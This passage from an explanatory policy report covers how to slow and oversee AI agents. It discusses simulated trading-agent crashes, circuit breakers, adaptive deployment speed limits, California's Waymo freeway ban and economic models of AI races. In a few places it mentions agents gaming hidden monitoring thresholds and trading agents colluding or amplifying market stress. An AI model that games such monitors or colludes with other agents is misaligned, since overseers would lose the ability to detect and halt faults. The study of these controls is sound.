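Slower decisions didn't prevent every crash. When a fake headline reached 400 agents that decided every 240 seconds, the price fell by at least 5% in every run, whichever model they followed. When each agent instead had its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, only 13% of runs crashed. Spreading the orders out seems to have helped, though these agents were also slower on average. With 600 agents on such varied cycles, 97% of runs crashed. Most of the simulated agents followed recorded answers. When Luna made the decisions live after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, as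 often as with the recorded answers.

Kohli simulated a slower business, AI advisers managing clients' portfolios. The model uses formulas rather than live language models and draws on share returns from 1990 to 2022. Kohli compared agents that check risk daily and trade at once with a traditional automated adviser that reviews clients monthly on staggered dates. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the fall caused by the advisers was between 1.47 and 1.90 times as large with the agents as with the traditional one, although the results varied widely between runs.

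Spreading each trade over five days reduced this fall by 24%, and over ten days by 36%. Clients did no worse, because large trades move prices less when advisers carry them out slowly. Giving agents different thresholds for cutting risk reduced the fall more, by 52%.

Slowing down or varying agents' automatic risk rules seems more useful against a general crash than using models from different companies, though diversity still limits the damage when one provider's model goes wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models traded more alike, even across companies. When all the agents in a simulated market were given the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The study didn't vary speed, however. In Kohli's model, more diverse providers made no difference to market-wide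 selling. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while their automatic risk rules made them all sell at once.

### Why the stopping rule must be faster than the agent

Slow agents may still be hard for people to supervise, because hundreds of agents that each need four minutes to decide can react to one headline in the same four minutes. In one of Wang and Saxena's runs, nothing happened until the agents' orders arrived, and then the price fell from $100 to about $91. If each agent had needed another round of reasoning to decide whether to stop, most would have decided after the crash.

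The freeze therefore has to run in ordinary software that reads prices directly, without waiting for the model. This rule alone cut the average price fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

A fast rule can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. When Wang and Saxena added this pause to the market, it was never triggered in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

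A loss limit for a large population of agents should stop them from trading without forcing them to sell. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks made the price fall by more than half, because each wave of sales set off the next.

Fast rules also produce false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the freeze was triggered an average of 0.6 times for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for 400 agents following Google's Gemini. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented nearly all the damage. A few needless ten-minute pauses are a minor inconvenience for most private investors, but they could be serious for a firm that relies on constant trading to limit its risks.

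### Controlled markets for agents

Agents that shop, book travel or negotiate could run into similar problems. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which people prefer agents that haggle ever faster for them. They warn that a crash in such a market could spread to the rest of the economy, and suggest partly separating the two, perhaps with a special currency for agents.

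A second proposal from Google DeepMind, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), adapts several tools from finance. Every agent would need a cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner before it could enter the market. Automatic monitoring would look for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The market could first charge particular agents more or limit how many requests they may send. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential agent activity until somebody worked out what was wrong.

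Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on interactions between agents. If the tax were a tenth of a cent per interaction, an agent that asks 20 hotels for a price would pay two cents, while one that sends a million offers to wear down the other side would pay €1,000. This would discourage spam without much affecting ordinary use, but a single rate would also tax an unusually thorough search for a good deal.

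These proposals are untested, and separating agents from the outside world makes them less useful. An AI travel agent that can't spend real money can't book a holiday, but every connection to the outside world is a route by which trouble can spread. Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of the monitoring from agents to stop them from gaming it. This might prevent a rush before a halt, since agents couldn't tell when the threshold was near, but firms would find it harder to plan around a hidden rule.

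Central banks are still studying the question. Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she didn't announce any. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are testing how language-model agents behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

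### Halting agents where no exchange stands in the middle

An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers. Many agents' transactions will not pass through a single system like this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations. A company that runs all the agents in a system can switch them off. Companies that share a platform can agree on rules, which could include a halt. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

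Several organisations could still stop part of the activity:

- Banks and payment networks can hold payments, but they can't stop agents from negotiating or signing contracts.
- A developer can suspend its model for every customer at once. This might stop a hospital's scheduling agent along with the trading agents that caused the problem, while agents built on rival models carried on. It also wouldn't work for models that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.
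- A regulator can order the firms it supervises to stop their agents. An order issued after the trouble starts will often come too late, so the firms would need automatic triggers in advance.

Kohli proposes a circuit breaker that no single platform controls. Each wealth-management platform would add up its clients' trades, and a cryptographic method would combine these totals so that the supervisor sees only the market-wide total, plus random noise to protect privacy. If the agents' combined trades exceeded 20% of normal market volume, every platform would have to keep its share within a joint cap of 10%. In the simulation, this reduced the fall caused by agents by 35%, but the breaker was active on 14.6% of days. When Kohli combined it with slower trades and varied risk thresholds, the reduction rose to 63%, and the breaker was needed on only 0.7% of days. With ten million clients, the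 noise made no measurable difference.

Pausing agents' transactions works only if all large platforms take part, since one that stayed out could keep selling while the others waited. Pauses also suit portfolios better than everyday purchases, which are harder to interrupt cleanly. If a payment network stops an agent halfway through booking a holiday, the customer may have a flight but no accommodation.

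Freezing bank transfers could recreate the problem that China had. If a bank's known policy is to freeze transfers once 5% of its deposits have left, each savings agent has a reason to withdraw at 4%. The bank could instead slow transfers gradually as withdrawals mount, which would remove the single threshold, but customers whose agents moved first would still get their money sooner.

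## Slowing the deployment of agents

Circuit breakers and rate limits slow agents that are already in use. A bank can also limit how many customers get an agent at first, and raise the number as it learns more. Economists have recently studied when the benefits of such a delay outweigh what customers lose by waiting. Most of their work is theoretical and treats AI as a single technology, so it is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding how fast a particular agent should spread.

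### The value of waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, schools that depend on language models might be unable to drop them after learning that they harm students.

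Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) for as long as nothing goes wrong. A sector should switch once the following holds:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

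The left side is the extra output that the sector gets each year from switching. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, so μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain the resulting loss, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage, δ*Q*ₙ, exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate *g* converts a growing yearly amount into a present value.

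In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one improves by 2.6%. In a sector where the damage would be twice the new technology's output, switching after 20 years without a disaster would raise output by 12.7%, but the expected loss would still be 27.5% of output a year. The gain overtakes the expected loss only in about year 29.

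Adoption across all sectors takes about 40 years in this illustration, but almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year. Faster improvement slows adoption because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

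Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the 40 years shouldn't be read as a forecast. The starting probability, for instance, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

Firms switch too early in this model because they count only the damage they bear themselves. Suppose the damage in a sector would be four times its output, and the firm would bear half of it. The firm makes the same calculation as the sector above and switches in about year 29, although society would be better off if the firm waited until about year 40. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which might therefore adopt AI early.

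One proposed remedy is to let sectors where the technology could do little damage adopt it freely, and to bar other sectors from adopting it until a set date. A regulator could apply the same idea to a bank by allowing it to use agents to compare savings accounts now, but not to sign loans until later.

### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and argues that it leaves out harms that appear only in real use. If harms can be discovered only through use, people learn nothing about them by delaying adoption.

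Suppose an agent would produce €10 million of benefits a year, with a 30% chance that it also causes €40 million of damage a year. On average it costs society €2 million a year, so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would keep it off the market. But suppose a year of full use reveals whether the agent is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it. Society loses an average of €2 million in the first year and gains an average of €7 million in the second, because there is a 70% chance that the agent is harmless and stays in use. If nobody can withdraw the agent, society loses an average of €2 million in each year.

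Gans therefore favours faster adoption when harms appear only in use and adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, a regulator who was optimistic beforehand should slow down, while a pessimistic one may find a limited trial worthwhile for the information it provides. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for products such as drugs, but it works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as when students stop making an effort because a chatbot can write their essays.

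In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises in direct proportion to use. For many faults, this overstates the case for a fast launch. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 customers has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. The bank would learn very little more about that fault by adding another three million customers. But a small trial can't show what happens when many agents withdraw deposits in the same hour, because it has too few agents to cause a bank run. The argument for learning through use is therefore strongest for harms that arise when many agents act together, which are also some of the hardest to undo.

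An organization that deploys an agent has some control over how easily it can reverse that decision. A bank that keeps its loan officers for a year after introducing an agent can withdraw the agent much more easily than one that dismisses them in the first month.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The firm learns both by doing, as the scale grows, and by waiting, as time passes. Discovering some side effects may require both, because they become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough.

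Unlike society, the firm gives more weight to gains than to harms. It may also know things the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can't be sure what the firm will learn or how strongly it favors gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst case for society, across everything the firm might know or want.

Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm can choose any scale up to the maximum without paying a fee. To find the right maximum, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the firm itself with only its own information.

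The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. No policy can guarantee a better outcome than the path the regulator would choose itself, because the firm may know no more than the regulator. If the firm does know more, it may stay below the limit. Because it cares less about harm than society does, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also good enough for society. If what it learns makes it too optimistic, the limit stops it.

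A tax alone doesn't offer this protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that a firm may stay just optimistic enough to keep expanding at every step, even though society would want it to stop. Without a hard limit, society's worst-case losses can grow without bound.

### A three-year example

Suppose a bank can offer its agent to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 customers, and can't take it away from customers who already have it. The figures are invented, and future years count as much as the present:

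- If the agent is sound, society gains €1 million, €5 million or €10 million a year, depending on the number of customers.
- If the agent is faulty, society loses €1 million, €12 million or €100 million a year. The loss grows faster than the number of customers because many faulty agents can react to one another.
- There is a 70% chance that the agent is sound. There is a 10% chance of a fault that appears as soon as 10,000 customers use the agent. There is also a 10% chance of a fault that outside researchers discover by the start of year 2, and a 10% chance of one that they discover by the start of year 3.

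The bank bears only one eighth of any loss. If no fault has appeared, the regulator's best limit and the bank's own preference are as follows:

| Year | Chance that a fault remains | Speed limit | What the bank would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10,000 customers | 50,000 customers |
| 2 | 12.5% | 50,000 customers | 100,000 customers |
| 3 | 0% | 100,000 customers | 100,000 customers |

If a fault appears, the regulator freezes the limit at the current number. Under this rule, society gains €8.1 million on average over the three years. If the regulator instead banned the agent until year 3, society would gain only €6.9 million, because it would lose two years of benefits. If the bank followed its own preference, society would lose €7.6 million on average, although the bank would do well.

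The bank's engineers may also learn things that the regulator doesn't know. If they find a fault in year 1, the bank will stop expanding, because a known fault costs it money too. But suppose they only rule out the fault that would have come to light in year 2. The chance of a fault then falls to 12.5%, and the bank would expect to gain about €7 million a year by offering the agent to everyone. The speed limit prevents the bank from doing so, which would cause society an expected loss of nearly €4 million a year.

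Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would still want to keep its policy later. A promise to hold the limit at 10,000 customers permanently would fail this test, because in year 3 the regulator would know that the agent was sound and would want to lift the limit. Another policy, which sets the same yearly limits but pays the bank for expanding up to them, can give the same worst-case guarantee. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, because they encourage the bank to expand despite bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the plain adaptive limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and passes this test.

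### What the speed limit takes for granted

The proof covers a single firm. If ten banks each offered an agent to 10,000 customers, 100,000 people would have one in the first year, and many of the agents might run on the same model. A regulator would then have to cap the total and divide it among banks competing for customers.

The regulator must also be able to observe the scale of deployment and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat breaking the limit as infinitely expensive, but real fines are finite. In the example, once 10,000 customers have tried the agent without a fault appearing, the bank would gain about €2.5 million on average by going to 50,000 in year 1. A fine of €1 million wouldn't deter it, even if the bank were certain to be caught.

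To set the limit, the regulator also needs some idea of the possible harm and of how quickly evidence will arrive. The guarantee holds even when the regulator is uncertain about the firm, but it doesn't protect society if the regulator misjudges the technology. If the largest possible loss in the example were €12 million instead of €100 million, holding the bank to 50,000 customers in year 2 would be needlessly strict.

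Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set such limits and how to monitor them. With hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature. In their view, more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm, and building them has taught people a great deal. This example illustrates that an adaptive limit should sometimes be loose enough to have no effect.

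### Adoption speed and retraining

Even if everybody knew exactly what agents would do, fast deployment could still cause harm because people need time to adjust. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models workers who lose their jobs to AI and have to retrain. The model assumes that AI eventually takes over 35% of tasks on both a slow and a fast path, so only the speed differs. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path.

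The retraining system can return about 2.6% of the workforce to jobs each year. Displacement peaks at about that rate on the slow path, but at nearly 9% of the workforce a year on the fast path. The queue for retraining then grows, and wages fall temporarily in the jobs that retrained workers move into. On the fast path, 26% of displaced workers give up and leave the labour force for good, compared with 8% on the slow path, a share that Levy Yeyati set to match American data.

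Faster adoption can still be the better choice because it brings productivity gains sooner. In the main scenario, the fast path raises welfare if full adoption would make labour more than 7.2% more productive than at the start. The threshold for market output alone is higher, at 12%, because that measure places no value on the time of people who have stopped working. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the optimistic scenario, productivity rises by 9.4%, so the fast path raises welfare but not market output. In the cautious one, productivity rises by 4.1%, and the fast path raises welfare only if retraining capacity is about twice as large.

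A firm that automates early doesn't bear the cost of lengthening the queue. At the peak of the slow path, each additional displaced worker costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years after the peak, the cost is 0.46 years. A firm may therefore automate during the peak even when society would gain if it waited.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If AI eventually takes over 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the welfare threshold falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. Nobody has measured the economy's total retraining capacity, and Levy Yeyati presents it as a range of scenarios. The model also covers AI in general, not just agents. But it suggests expanding retraining first as an alternative to slowing deployment. If retraining capacity grows by 5% a year, the threshold falls to 6.5%.

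### Ceilings and deadlines for development

Some proposals would slow the development of AI models rather than their deployment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap like this and a development deadline that would keep safety work from causing delays long enough for a foreign rival to catch up.

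Gan expresses risk as a hazard rate, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. In Gan's scenario, without further safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger enough would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 months of development at full speed and a delay of up to 12 months.

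The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At 57%, no computing power is left for development, so a workable plan needs somewhat higher productivity. In that plan, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path, which by then needs a smaller share because total computing power has grown. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, it reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

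The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and a regulator would need some way to assess the monthly risk itself. But Gan's point also applies to deployment. Some of the danger comes from each month a model is in use, and some from each step to a more capable model. Slowing the steps keeps existing models in use for longer, so delay reduces risk only if people use the time to make those models safer.

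### California's driverless cars

Driverless cars are a practical test of gradual deployment. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment to the public. A company must meet more requirements at each stage, and the DMV can restrict a permit after granting it.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. The order covered Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles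 that were holding back traffic.

Similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to keep them out of freeway construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV acted because the problem had recurred despite earlier restrictions and fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It also paused freeway rides outside California, where California's order didn't apply, but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas that had freeway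 rides as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

This seems to closely resemble an adaptive speed limit, except that the DMV could also reduce the scale. The history also partly supports Gans. Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in stages on public roads, but they still made these mistakes in service. The regulator learned about the fault through use and could reverse the deployment before anybody was hurt. But the May incidents had already revealed the problem, and the first corrections didn't solve it. When a company reports a fix, a regulator needs evidence that it works before loosening a limit.

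Delay can also lead to more injuries. Waymo has published analyses in which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If the reduction were 80%, a rule that kept Waymo's cars off the road would lead to 80 more injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100.

This is a strong argument against holding back the whole service. It is weaker against the freeway ban, because an average over all of Waymo's miles may hide a particular danger on freeways. A car that hits a road crew at speed could kill several people, and such accidents may be too rare to show up in the average. Without Waymo, some passengers would also have taken a train or stayed home instead of driving. By restricting only freeways, the DMV kept most of the safety benefit while addressing the known fault.

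### Why cars are easier to limit than software agents

The DMV's order worked quickly for reasons that apply only partly to AI agents:

| What made the limit enforceable | Waymo's cars | A bank's own agent | A general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit to restrict | Yes, from the DMV | The bank's authorisation | Often none |
| A measurable scale | Cars, miles and types of road | Customers, transfers and sums of money | Accounts, but each user may run many copies |
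| A visible boundary | The freeway entrance | Permissions in the bank's systems | Often none, because the agent can use any website |
| An operator that can stop every copy | Waymo | The bank | The developer, unless people run the model themselves |
| Visible failures | Other drivers can film them | The bank's records | Sometimes nobody notices |

A bank's own agent is fairly similar to a robotaxi in that a regulator can limit how many people use it. A financial regulator could let the bank offer the agent to 10,000 customers, check the payment records after six months and then raise the limit. The regulator would also have to limit what the agent does for each customer. Otherwise the bank could stay at 10,000 customers while the agent went from comparing savings accounts to arranging mortgages.

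General-purpose agents are much harder to limit in this way. It is easy to tell when a car is on a freeway, but an agent that fills in a loan application through a customer's browser can look like the customer. If a regulator capped the number of accounts, one user could still run 50 copies of the agent from a single account. The developer could count the copies running on its own servers. But if people had downloaded the model, a regulator that found a fault in it would have no practical way to recall it.

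Agents are also less tied to a location than robotaxis. Waymo has to drive in California to serve passengers there, so the state's order covers every ride, but a developer can serve Californian customers from computers almost anywhere. Customers who can't get an agent from one company may also find a similar one elsewhere. If they do, the limit slows the company that obeys it more than it slows the spread of agents.

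## Why competing firms move faster than they would choose together

A company that obeys a limit while its rivals ignore it can lose customers to them, so it has a reason to resist any limit that binds it alone. The broader argument that competition defeats limits on AI has four premises:

1. A firm gains by moving faster than its rivals.
2. Part of the harm from moving fast falls on others.
3. Rules arrive later than adoption.
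4. Adoption creates dependence, which makes rules harder to impose.

If all four conditions hold, limits weaken over time, even when most of the people involved want to keep them. Late rules and dependence mainly concern governments and customers. Private gain and harm to others concern the firms, and economists have modelled both in some detail.

A firm's speed can harm its rivals or the public. If it mainly harms rivals, all the firms could gain from an agreement to slow down. If it mainly harms the public, the firms may be happy with the pace, and leaving them to agree among themselves won't help.

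### A race with one winner

The mathematical version of the argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

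A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes it ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

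With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams compete and enmity is 0.5, both take every precaution.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know their own and each other's capabilities. The stronger team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

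In the model, teams can knowingly run a risk they would all prefer to avoid. But each team chooses only once, so none can slow down in return for a rival doing the same. Real developers release AI models every few months and watch each other closely, which makes such an exchange at least possible.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. Each chooses a development speed, from zero up to a maximum, and can change it at any time in response to the other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed.

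There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur, with hazard rate λ. A firm's profit grows at the rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at the rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster happens. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. With a discount rate *r* of 15%, each firm's future profits are worth the following multiples of its current annual profit:

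| What both firms do | Calculation | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the threshold | 1/(0.15 − 0.05) | 10 |
| Race, with a hazard of 3% a year | 1/(0.15 + 0.03 − 0.10) | 12.5 |
| Race, with a hazard of 8% a year | 1/(0.15 + 0.08 − 0.10) | 7.7 |

In general, joint restraint is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Restraint is therefore worth at least as much when

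λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth both firms give up by slowing down together, which here is half of 10%, or 5% a year. If the hazard is above 5%, the two firms would sign a binding agreement to keep to the threshold. The discount rate cancels out because this example uses a constant hazard. If the hazard instead rises as firms get further above the threshold, more patient firms have a stronger reason to hold back.

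### What the firms do without an agreement

The condition just derived says which outcome the firms would choose together, but each firm has to choose its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also look for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its strategy alone. They compare two strategies. One is to race whatever happens. The other is to hold back at the threshold as long as the rival keeps level, with a firm that is behind racing to catch up. In the numerical example there are three regions:

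| Hazard above the threshold | Strategies that are equilibria | What the firms would choose together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only | Racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or restraint | Restraint |
| Above 15% a year | Restraint only | Restraint |

The lower cutoff happens to equal the condition for joint restraint. Below it, restraint can't last because either firm can abandon it and be sure of earning at least what it would earn if both raced. Above it, a firm that abandons restraint starts a race that is worth less to it than restraint, so it has a reason to hold back.

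Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the firm does. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up half of its own 30% growth without getting the rival to slow down. The leader therefore slows only if the hazard is above 15%. A firm that is level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down, because the rival will create the danger anyway.

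Between the two cutoffs, both firms want restraint but may be stuck in a race. Some executives describe their situation this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

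Below the lower cutoff, the firms race at the pace they would choose together, but that pace may still be too fast for everybody else, because the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. At a hazard of 3%, racing adds 2.5 years of current profit for each firm, or five years of one firm's profit in total. With the same discount rate, the expected present cost of a disaster is 0.03/(0.15 + 0.03), or one sixth, of what it would cost when it happened. Racing is therefore a net loss for society if a disaster would cost outsiders more than 30 times one firm's annual profit, unless customers gain enough from the faster progress. An agreement between the two firms wouldn't prevent this loss, because neither wants to slow down.

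Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less by holding back. If the threshold rises at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%, and a hazard of 8% is then enough to rule out permanent racing. Nobody has measured α, β or λ for real AI companies, so the model can't show which region they are in. It does show that competition makes restraint impossible only under some conditions.

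### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

Restraint depends on each firm expecting its rival to notice if it speeds up. But firms develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what has been deployed.

A firm can then race secretly for *L* years before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can't close this lead if both firms race from then on. With a one-year lag and the figures above, the lead equals half a year of development at full speed. The race is still dangerous for the firm that cheated, but that firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

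In the numerical example, if the hazard is 6% a year, restraint holds only if the lag is no longer than about one year. If the hazard is 8%, restraint holds with a lag of up to about three years, because the race that follows is worse for the firm that cheats. Restraint fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, firms could therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator see and report their internal progress, which would shorten the lag.

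This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that ignorance was safer. The difference is what a firm can do with the information. In their model, a team learns how strong its rival is and can only use this to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can respond if it isn't. Public benchmark scores may allow some of both, since they show how close rivals are and how fast they are moving.

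*Racing to Ruin* complicates the case for transparency. In its model, a firm that stops development can't restart, and danger comes only from further development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops beyond a certain point. If they find out after a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which both continue until a disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. With little trust, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

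### The race as an experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play a race online. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

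In each round, players earned one unit each if both chose Safe and two each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But winners and tied players could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

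If each player makes the same choice in every round, these rules give one player the following average earnings:

| Choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| You Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| You Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Under the two higher caps, a pair that always played Safe would earn much more than a pair that always played Unsafe. But the prize made playing Unsafe occasionally tempting. A single Unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and in a nine-round game it carried only a 10% risk of a setback, even under the highest cap.

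Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but they weren't. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the study's title came from later, exploratory analysis. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, apparently to catch up. But this pattern was clear only when both players had just chosen Safe, and even then it was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

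There is better evidence that players copied their rivals, which is how one firm's haste would turn into a general race. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were roughly twice as high, but in the type of analysis planned in advance the effect was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

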